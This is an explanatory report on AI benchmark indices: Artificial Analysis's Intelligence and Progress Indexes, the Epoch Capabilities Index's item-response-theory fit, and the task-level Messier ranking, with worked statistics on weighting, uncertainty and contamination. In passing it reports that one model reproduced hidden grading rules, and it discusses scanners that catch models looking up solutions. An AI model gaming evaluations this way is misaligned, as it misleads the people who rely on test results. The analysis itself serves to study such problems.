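|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 office tasks from four long business projects | 15% | Private |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across business apps such as Gmail and Salesforce | 5% | Private |
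| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% | Public |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source projects | 15% | Private |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | Public |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific research workflows | 15% | Public |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | Private |
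| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | Private |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | Public |

Most of the tests give a percentage, which the firm multiplies by the test's weight. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 0.15, so the test adds about 8.9 points to its total. Some tests restrict partial credit. An answer on GDP.pdf must meet every criterion on a list, and a model that breaks one of AutomationBench's rules gets nothing for that task, even if it finished the rest. AA-Omniscience contributes an accuracy score, which counts for 10% of the index, and a second score, worth 5%, that rewards models for admitting they don't know an answer instead of making one up.

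AA-Briefcase has no natural percentage, because models hand in documents that vary in quality. Artificial Analysis checks each submission against a list of requirements, and judge models compare pairs of submissions for their analysis and presentation. The three judges for these comparisons come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one of them decides each pair. The firm turns the results into an Elo rating, the system that chess uses, in which a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. It fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1000 and converts every other rating like this:

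score = (rating − 500) / 2000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating at launch, 1812. That converts to 0.656, or 9.8 of the 15 points available. A lead of 133 rating points is worth one point on the index. On the standard Elo scale, a model with that lead would win about two thirds of its comparisons.

Elo ratings shift whenever new models join the comparisons. To keep published totals stable, the firm freezes each model's rating in the index when it adds that model. Two models added months apart therefore have ratings based on different sets of opponents.

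The rest of the calculation can be checked by averaging the category scores. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, calculated scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. These average 26.05, compared with an official total of 26.0. He warns that the match is not always this close, because the ratings on the firm's model pages keep changing after the firm freezes the ones used in the index.

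Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55, all at maximum effort. These gaps are too small to establish an order. In January VentureBeat reported the firm's estimate that the index had a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on running some models more than ten times. Repeated runs measure how much a model's results vary on the same questions, but not how much they would change with different questions. The four coding and science tests make up half the index and have only 308 tasks in total. By the formula for pass-or-fail tasks, these tests alone give a model's total score a standard error of up to 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is about the same if their results have a correlation of 0.5, so a lead has to be about 3 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

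### What changed between January and November 2026

| Version | Date (2026) | Tests dropped | Tests added or upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | 16 June | IFBench | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | None | New grader models, newer τ³-Banking tasks |
| 4.2 | 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
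| 4.3 | September | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 5 | 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience v1.1, CritPt v2 |
| 5.0.1 | November | None | More robust grading of CritPt v2 |

Artificial Analysis usually dropped a test because it was saturated, as with the three it removed in January. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions, no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. The firm dropped GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason. It was also trying to make the index more like real work. GDPval-AA, which asks models for the documents, slides and spreadsheets that people in 44 occupations produce, had the largest weight in June, at 20%. Its weight fell to 10% in September, and the firm dropped it in version 5.

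Updates that neither add nor drop a test can also change scores. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated the τ³-Banking tasks. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points even though the model had not changed. That is nearly the gap between first and third place in version 5. Two more patches in September replaced the judge models for the pairwise comparisons and changed how the firm calculates Elo ratings.

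The index's tests stayed the same for eleven weeks over the summer. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September, it said it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" while companies launched major models. An update during those launches could have changed the ranking of competing models for reasons unrelated to their ability. But the delay also meant that GPQA Diamond still made up 6% of the index after the strongest models had stopped differing on it. The firm decided that frontier models were advancing too quickly to wait for version 5, and it changed the tests again later in September.

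None of the ten tests in January's version 4.0 remained in its original form in version 5, but four have successors. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a different set of tasks from the version used in January. The firm cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removing those that were too easy or already public, and corrected faulty ones. It also dropped 30 of CritPt's 70 problems because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts.

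### Why open-weight models fell further behind

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. In version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the gap at 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 46. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's parameters, and the best model that people could already download scored 32, which is 26 points behind Claude.

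Version 5 also raised the share of the index that comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. That share was 18% in June, 40% after version 4.2 and 60% in version 5, based on the published weights. Artificial Analysis wants to make it harder for companies to train for the tests. The wider gap could mean that the old public tests overstated the ability of open-weight models, whose developers had trained on similar questions. Or the new tests could be harder and involve longer tasks, at which the leading closed models are better.

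If the hidden questions were the main cause, Kimi should have lost the most ground on the private tests. The published scores account for most of the 12 points:

| Test | Access | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the gap (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
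| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Private | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The figure for Kimi on FrontierCode is an upper limit, because the best open-weight model on that test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%. The two public tests account for nearly 7 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science is weak evidence here, because it is new and developers have had little time to train for it. The HLE-Diamond result is more informative, because its questions come from an exam that has been public for much longer. Any advantage from training on them should have narrowed the gap, yet Kimi is furthest behind on this test.

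The gap between a model's scores at low and maximum effort also grew in version 5, from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Contamination can't explain this growth, because a model has the same training data at both settings. The new tests therefore separate strong and weak performances more than the old ones did.

But the gap between settings grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2, while the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model quadrupled. The rest of that growth may come partly from open-weight models being weaker at science and at recalling specialised facts, and partly from the old tests overstating their ability. The coding results fit the second explanation. Kimi leads all models on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, but scores no more than 28% on the private FrontierCode. Kimi also reproduced hidden grading rules in *Benchleaking Is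 Accelerating*. The two coding tests cover different kinds of work, though, so this doesn't prove that Kimi's developers trained for Terminal-Bench. Harder tests are probably the main reason for the wider gap, and inflated scores on public tests a smaller one.

### Who can check the private tests

Most of the material behind 60% of the index is hidden, so outsiders can't check it for errors. Scale and OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Pro by reading its public tasks, while the errors in FrontierMath took much longer to find. Artificial Analysis has published samples of AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, so readers can see what the questions look like, but they can't tell how many of the hidden ones are faulty. The firm also wrote both tests, which together make up 30% of the index.

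FrontierCode, which makes up another 15%, comes from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. Cognition built it with the maintainers of open-source projects, and each task requires a model to change one of those projects. Hidden tests and a list of criteria determine whether a maintainer would accept the change. An attempt scores zero if it fails any criterion classed as blocking, or if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution. Otherwise, the score depends on how many of the criteria the change meets.

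This design deals with several weaknesses of SWE-bench, including its acceptance of patches that pass the tests but that a maintainer would reject. Artificial Analysis also runs the models itself, in its own harness. But Cognition chose the tasks, wrote the criteria and supplied the grading program, and it has a commercial interest in how coding models compare. There is no sign that it favoured any model. However, Artificial Analysis gave FrontierCode 2.0 its 15% weight on the day Cognition released it, so other researchers had no time to examine even its general design beforehand. An independent reviewer with access to the tasks could estimate the error rate without publishing them.

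### The science weight at which Astra would lead

Six different models lead at least one of the nine tests, so the overall ranking depends on how much each test counts. GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Claude Opus 5.5 overall but ahead in science, and it would rank first if science counted for enough of the total.

Within the science category, Terminal-Bench-Science counts for 60% and CritPt for 40%. Opus 5.5 scored 59% and 61% on these tests, which averages 59.8. Astra scored 63% and 72%, which averages 66.6. Subtracting each model's science points from its total and dividing the rest by 0.75 gives its average in the other three categories, 57.4 for Opus and 53.8 for Astra. If science has weight w and the other categories share the remainder equally, the two totals are the same when

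66.6w + 53.8(1 − w) = 59.8w + 57.4(1 − w)

This simplifies to 6.8w = 3.6(1 − w), so w is about 0.35.

| | Science average | Average of the other categories | Total with science at 25% | Total with science at 35% | Total with science at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.6 | 53.8 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 59.6 |

This calculation mixes two effort settings. Astra's total of 57 comes from its maximum setting, but its 72% on CritPt, the best result the firm reported, comes from its high setting. If Astra scored 65% on CritPt at maximum effort, it would need a science weight of 40% to overtake Opus, and if it scored 61%, the same as Opus, it would need 47%.

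Rounding matters even more, because totals of 58 and 57 could be almost two points apart or almost equal. Even with the 72% figure, the threshold could therefore be anywhere from just over 25% to about 42%. The firm has also regraded CritPt since it published these scores.

Artificial Analysis has changed its weights by almost as much as the ten-point shift in this example. It gave agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, 25% of the index in January and 34% in June. In October the category, by then called knowledge work, went back to 25%. No experiment can show which weight is right, because that depends on what the reader wants a model for. A laboratory choosing a model for physics research could reasonably prefer Astra, and a company that mainly produces reports could prefer Opus.

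### Weighting tests by how well they separate the leaders

Other researchers have tried to calculate weights from the scores themselves. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, proposes a method for banks that want to narrow down a list of models. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, sorted 452 public benchmarks by the kind of work they test and collected published scores for 288 models. Each benchmark's weight is

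weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models released in the past year, coverage is the share of recent models that have a score on the benchmark, and recency measures how new those models are. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the benchmark's weight is their product. A benchmark that separates the leaders well but has few recent scores gets very little weight, for example 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. Hudson then compares models in pairs on every benchmark and updates their Elo ratings, and benchmarks with more weight change the ratings more.

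With this method, a saturated test fades out without anyone having to decide when to remove it. This has a limited effect on rankings, because a saturated test already has little influence on them in an ordinary weighted average. If all the leading models score about 95% on a test with a 6% weight, it adds about 5.7 points to each of their totals and doesn't change their order. Removing it mainly makes room for a test that separates them.

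A wide spread of scores is also an unreliable sign of a good test. On CritPt's 40 problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 8 points, compared with 1.6 on HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions. Models of equal ability could therefore differ more on CritPt by chance, and Hudson's formula would count that as better discrimination. Hudson expects the method to suppress contaminated benchmarks, which it will do if all the leading models have memorised the answers. But if only a few have, the spread widens and the benchmark gains weight.

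Hudson compared this formula with three simpler ones, including equal weights for all benchmarks. The four formulas ranked the whole set of models similarly, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.90 between any two. Among the ten best models for one area of banking work, some moved by up to four places, and the top two swapped when the weights were based only on discrimination. As with Opus and Astra, the choice of weights matters most when models have similar scores.

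Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, based on which kinds of work it thinks matter, and anyone who disagrees can recalculate the total. Hudson's weights depend on which tests currently separate models, whether or not the skills tested are important. A test of compliance with banking rules might matter a great deal to a bank, but it would get little weight if few developers reported scores on it, a limitation that Hudson acknowledges. Hudson's weights also change as new models appear, so a model's rating can change without any new test results for that model.

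### The Progress Index

Replacing tests has made the Intelligence Index a poor record of progress. The top score was 73 just before version 4.0 and 50 or less just after it. It climbed to 63 in August but was 58 when version 5 appeared, even though the best models had improved in the meantime. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, according to PYMNTS.

Rerunning every old model on the new tests would solve this, but the firm has done so for only some of them. In early November Raschka found version 5 scores for 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that have a page on the firm's site. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, stopped using the index for its chart of models released since 2023 because version 5 covered only the newest ones.

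Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 to provide a scale that stays the same over time. The firm says the new index uses item response theory so that people can compare models released years apart. According to its *AI Trends*, the firm now uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time and the falling price of a given level of ability. It still uses the Intelligence Index to rank current models.

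Item response theory can link versions of the index because it estimates each test's difficulty separately from each model's ability. Suppose model B scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one. If the index is a simple average, adding the new test cuts B's score from 80 to 50. Item response theory instead treats the new test as harder. B's odds of success are 4 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 4 on the new one, so the new test is 16 times as hard in terms of odds. If a later model, C, takes only the new test and scores 50%, its odds are four times B's. Its expected odds on the old test are therefore 16 to 1, or a score of about 94%. This simplified example assumes that scores on both tests depend equally strongly on ability.

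Before Artificial Analysis released its own version, the newsletter datamager built a similar scale from the firm's published scores, using old copies of the leaderboard from the Internet Archive to cover four periods of the index. The scale is anchored to models because a released model stays the same while the index's tests are replaced. The newsletter set OpenAI's o1 at 1200, which put GPT-4 Turbo at 530 and the best model of August 2026 at 1900. Each model's score stays fixed once it is set, and new models are scored relative to existing ones.

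The newsletter reports that adding new tests did not change the old scores, but this is because those scores were held fixed. A better check was to measure the same models again with the new tests. Their scores stayed within about 1% of the old ones, whereas the firm's published scores for some models had changed by as much as 50% between versions. The code is not yet public, so others can't easily repeat the check.

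Fixed scores also make permanent any linking errors caused by a leaked test. This could matter for open-weight models. In August the newsletter put one of them, Kimi K3, only 54 points behind the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of one or two months at the newsletter's estimated rates of progress. Those scores came from the tests used before version 5. If the old tests inflated open-weight models' scores, a scale that links the old tests to the new ones will understate how far behind those models were.

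## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale fitted across dozens of benchmarks

Epoch AI has published a long-run scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since 2025. It gives each AI model one number, based on the model's scores on whichever of the index's benchmarks it has been tested on. In September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI fits one formula to all the scores at once, which determines how hard each benchmark is and how much each score counts, whereas Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand.

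### The formula

Like the Progress Index, the ECI uses item response theory, which gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. The simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, describes a question by its difficulty alone. A common extension adds a slope, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones.

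Epoch AI uses the version with slopes, but treats each whole benchmark as if it were one question that a model can get partly right. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, the number that Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as C passes D.

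A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, because the exponent is then zero.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.37, which gives 59%. The same calculation at other values shows how the two tests differ:

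| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |

Epoch AI gives 25% for ARC-AGI at 140, presumably because it uses a more exact slope.

Two models with ECIs of 145 and 150 should differ by 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 10 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI separates them much better. ARC-AGI loses this advantage at ECIs of 160 and 165, because both models score close to its maximum, while their WeirdML scores still differ by 7 percentage points. A model needs 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and 35 on WeirdML. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released about 14 months apart, differ by 20 ECI points. At that pace, the best models would go from 20% to 80% in about nine months on ARC-AGI and about two years on WeirdML.

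Only the differences between models' ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is because, in the formula, a 10-point gain always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is about 8 for ARC-AGI and about 2 for WeirdML.

### Estimating all the values together

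Epoch AI has to estimate a capability for each of 264 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 59 benchmarks, from the scores alone. Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent reconstruction by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, used a larger set of benchmarks and had scores for only 6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

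Three models from an early version of the index, whose underlying scores Epoch AI published, show how a few results can place a model on the scale. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition.

| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | Early ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 7% | 1% | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking) | 58% | 3% | 139.2 |
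| GPT-5 (medium) | 87% | 25% | 150.0 |

Suppose we know only the first and last ECIs and want to place Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α × (C − D)

On OTIS Mock AIME, the left-hand side is −2.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.90 for GPT-5. It rises by 4.49 over 20 ECI points, so the slope is about 0.22 and the difficulty about 141.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 58% then corresponds to an ECI of 143. The same steps for FrontierMath give a slope of 0.17, a difficulty of 156 and an ECI of 136 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two ECI estimates differ by almost seven points, and their average, just under 140, is close to the published 139.2.

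In the real fit, no model's capability is known in advance. Raising the estimate for one model makes every test it took look harder, which changes the estimates for the other models that took those tests. A computer therefore adjusts all the values together until they reproduce the table of scores as closely as possible.

Even then, the scores don't determine the scale completely. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

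These two anchors have no margin of error because they define the scale, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. An error in an anchor's scores therefore affects other models' results. If new data widened the underlying gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10%, the two anchors would stay at 130 and 150, but a model at 170 would drop to about 166.

### How the current fit handles uncertainty

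The current index uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. Epoch AI's software normally draws 4,000 sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, favouring those that fit the scores well. A model's published ECI is its average across the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so an upward trend in the index can't come from an assumption that newer models are better.

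The fit also needs a rule for how far a real score may stray from the expected one. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, as test scores do. The standard deviation around an expected score μ is

2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the benchmark's noise level, which the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. Epoch AI's starting assumption is that a typical benchmark has a σ of about 0.1. Scores would then vary by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, by 6 points around 90% and by 3 points around 98%.

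Ten points is a large amount of noise. Chance in the choice of questions would produce that much on a test with only 25 questions, but GPQA Diamond has 198, so its standard error is at most 3.6 points. The rest of the noise comes from differences in harness and from models being better at some kinds of work than their overall capability would predict.

A test's contribution depends on both its noise and its slope. Near its difficulty, ARC-AGI's expected score rises by about 5 points per ECI point, so a 10-point error in the score shifts the estimated ECI by about 2 points. WeirdML's rises by only 2 points per ECI point, so the same error shifts the estimate by 5. If the two tests are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score counts for much more in this range.

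Scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's position on the scale, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It then uses all of that model's scores, including the extreme ones. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* states the rule more loosely, as a minimum of four scores of any kind. Under the stricter rule, the index needs a steady supply of hard tests, because a new model that scores above 90% on most of the existing ones might not qualify.

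With four tests like WeirdML, the 90% interval would extend about 4 points either side of the estimate, even if Epoch AI knew the tests' difficulties and slopes exactly. Four points is a fifth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### What changed since the 2025 paper

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the formula.

| | 2025 paper | Index in September 2026 |
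|---|---|---|
| Data | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 264 models, 59 benchmarks |
| Fitting method | Least squares | Bayesian, with a beta distribution |
| Result for each model | One best value | An average and a 90% interval |
| Fixed points | The benchmark WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 |
| Data needed to include a model | Scores on more than three benchmarks | Four scores between 10% and 90% |

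Least squares finds the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues also added a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* still uses this older method for versions of the index limited to one field, such as mathematics.

The two methods differ most in practice when scores are near 0% or 100%. Under least squares, a 3-point miss counts the same whether the expected score is 50% or 98%. In the Bayesian fit, with a σ of 0.1, that miss is about a third of a standard deviation at 50% and a full standard deviation at 98%. The current index therefore gives more weight to small differences near the maximum, so errors in the answer key do more damage there.

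Google DeepMind paid for the 2025 paper and employed two of its five authors. Google's models appear in the index, but Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index is an independent product. The code is public, so outsiders can check whether the calculation treats Google's models differently.

### How the 2025 method did in tests

Ho and colleagues report that the formula explains 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The easily predicted difference between scores on easy and hard tests raises that figure. Within single benchmarks, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average for those with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line did just as well in ten-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores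 from the rest. The scores therefore don't show that the logistic curve is the right one, and the claim that equal gains are equally impressive everywhere on the scale depends partly on the choice of curve.

To check how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues refitted the model on 100 random subsets and measured how fast the frontier improved in each. The median was 0.54 units a year on the paper's scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the subsets gave between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the fixed point also changed the results little. These checks are stronger evidence for the long-run trend than for the ranking of close competitors, since a subset can give the same trend while swapping the top two models.

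Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train models to the test. They compared nine recent benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported publicly with ten that none had. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. This gap could easily be chance (the p-values averaged 0.22), but nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect. The comparison also averages over all developers, so it could miss a strong effect confined to some of them.

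Finally, Ho and colleagues compared their estimates with METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both to fit the relationship

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. For GPT-5, whose capability was 2.65 on the paper's scale, the relationship gives about 181 minutes. METR measured 138 on its original suite and 214 on the enlarged one.

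This was good evidence at the time because the index was fitted without METR's results. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the index as one of its benchmarks, so agreement between the two is now weaker evidence.

### Old tests as links, and the errors they bring

The September list includes many tests that other evaluators have retired, because the index needs them to connect old models with new ones. Scores from the early version of the index show why:

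| Model | Early ECI | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | no score | no score |
| Llama 2 70B | 117 | 70% | no score | no score |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | no score |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129 | no score | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | no score | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 150 | no score | 91% | 27% |

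LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here. GSM8K separates the models at the bottom of the table, and OTIS Mock AIME separates those at the top. GPT-4 took both, but it scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, too close to the maximum and minimum to link the two tests well. Tests of intermediate difficulty and the many other models that took more than one test provide a stronger connection. Without the old tests, Epoch AI would have little basis for placing the models of 2023 on the scale.

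Errors in the old tests' scores also carry over into the index. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model from Alibaba, had an early ECI of 114 and scored 84% on GSM8K, while three other models with ECIs of 113 to 114 scored between 54% and 63%. GSM8K had been public for almost three years by then, so Alibaba may have trained the model on its questions or similar ones, or the model may be unusually good at arithmetic problems. The formula has no term for either explanation, so the fit treats part of the extra score as general capability and the rest as noise.

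Mistakes at the old end of the scale are also unlikely to be found. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* identified eight older question-answering tests that nobody has run on a frontier model, and their most recent results come from models of mid-2024 or earlier.

The September list also includes SWE-bench Verified, but one inflated score has a limited effect on the index of a model with many other scores. If memorised fixes raise a model's result from 75% to 80% on a test with a slope of 0.1, that test alone would place the model about 3 ECI points too high. The model's index would rise by only about 0.3 points if it has ten equally informative scores, and by about 0.7 if it has four. Averaging doesn't help when the same problem affects most of a model's tests.

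### Corrections for guessing and faulty questions

Epoch AI adjusts some scores before fitting the index. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing gets 25% on average, so Epoch rescales the scores to make 25% count as zero. A raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%.

It also rescales tests with a known error rate so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. For the original FrontierMath, it assumes that 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of those in Tier 4 were faulty. GPT-5.4 Pro answered 18 of 48 Tier 4 problems correctly, so its raw score of 37.5% becomes 62.5%. When a model has taken both the original and the corrected problems, only the corrected score counts. The rescaling assumes that no model solves a faulty problem, so it gives too much credit to any model that solved one.

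The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate when scores are high. *Included benchmarks* gives error rates only for FrontierMath, but SWE-bench Verified illustrates the effect. A score of 80% becomes 89% if 10% of its tasks are faulty, the top of Epoch AI's estimate, and 96% if 16.4% are faulty, as OpenAI's audit implies. On a test with a slope of 0.1, those two adjusted scores are about 10 ECI points apart. The Anthropic model that scored 93.9% would exceed the maximum score implied by either error rate.

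Epoch AI also takes each model's best score on each benchmark across effort settings and providers, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A model that Epoch AI or others have run in many settings therefore has more chances of a lucky result. The published ECI may also combine results from settings that no user would use at the same time.

### Selective reporting and shifting scores

Developers choose which results to publish and may leave out the bad ones. In the earlier example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had an ECI of about 143 based on its OTIS Mock AIME score alone, but its weak FrontierMath result lowered that to just under 140. If the developer had reported those results itself, leaving out FrontierMath would have raised the model's ECI by about three points.

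Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges the risk of selective reporting and says that its own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce it, because they report unflattering results too. Of the 59 benchmarks, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. All but one of those 14 date from 2022 or earlier, so selective reporting is mainly a problem for older models and for comparisons between them and newer ones.

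Each refit can also change the scores of models that nobody has retested. The 2025 paper's capability estimates, converted to the ECI scale, show how large these changes can be. The early index and the paper used the same method on partly overlapping data.

| Model | Early index (147 models) | 2025 paper (179 models), converted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 119.9 | 120.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.1 | −0.6 |
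| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 136.5 | 0.0 |
| o1 (high) | 140.7 | 141.0 | +0.3 |
| o4-mini (high) | 143.5 | 145.4 | +1.9 |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | 146.4 | +2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.4 | +0.5 |

Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but o3 gained two points and tied Grok 4. The scores of the newest models in a fit are the most likely to change, because those models have the fewest results.

Unlike datamager's fixed scores, an old ECI estimate can be corrected by later data, so a quoted ECI needs a date, and values from different versions of the index aren't strictly comparable.

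By November 2026, Epoch AI had also warned that the index may understate how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones, because there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. Epoch AI doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but it could do so by fitting the index separately to private and public tests and comparing how open-weight models do on each.

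### Messier: a similar ranking from individual tasks

Epoch AI's formula uses average scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two similar halves would therefore double its influence on the index, even though no model had answered any more questions. FrontierMath already appears four times in the benchmark list, as two groups of tiers in two versions, though each model can contribute at most two of those scores.

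In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by collecting results on individual tasks. Their dataset has 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks, mostly tests in which models act as agents, and covers 11,891 tasks and 343 models. They gathered most of it from public releases and spent about $10,000 on new runs for six professional and scientific benchmarks. They removed tasks that every model passed or every model failed, since these can't separate models, and then fitted Rasch's original formula, in which each task has a difficulty but no slope. For each model, they kept only the best harness on each benchmark.

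They found a rank correlation of 0.84 between their ranking and Epoch AI's for the 74 models that appeared in both. The correlation was 0.85 for coding (56 models) and 0.84 for mathematics (63 models). Adding slopes barely changed the order.

A correlation of 0.84 is high, but among 74 models it still means that a typical model's position differs by about 12 places between the two rankings. As with LiveBench's rankings, the wide spread of ability among the models also makes a high correlation easier to reach. At least eight of Messier's benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, are also in Epoch AI's list, so the two rankings aren't independent. The result is still useful evidence that Epoch AI's broad ordering doesn't depend on its use of averages or its particular formula.

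Using individual tasks creates a different imbalance, because benchmarks with more tasks count for more. The three SWE-bench sets supply 23% of Messier's tasks, while METR's RE-Bench supplies five. Krsteski and colleagues also warn against treating the estimates for models with few results as an overall ranking.

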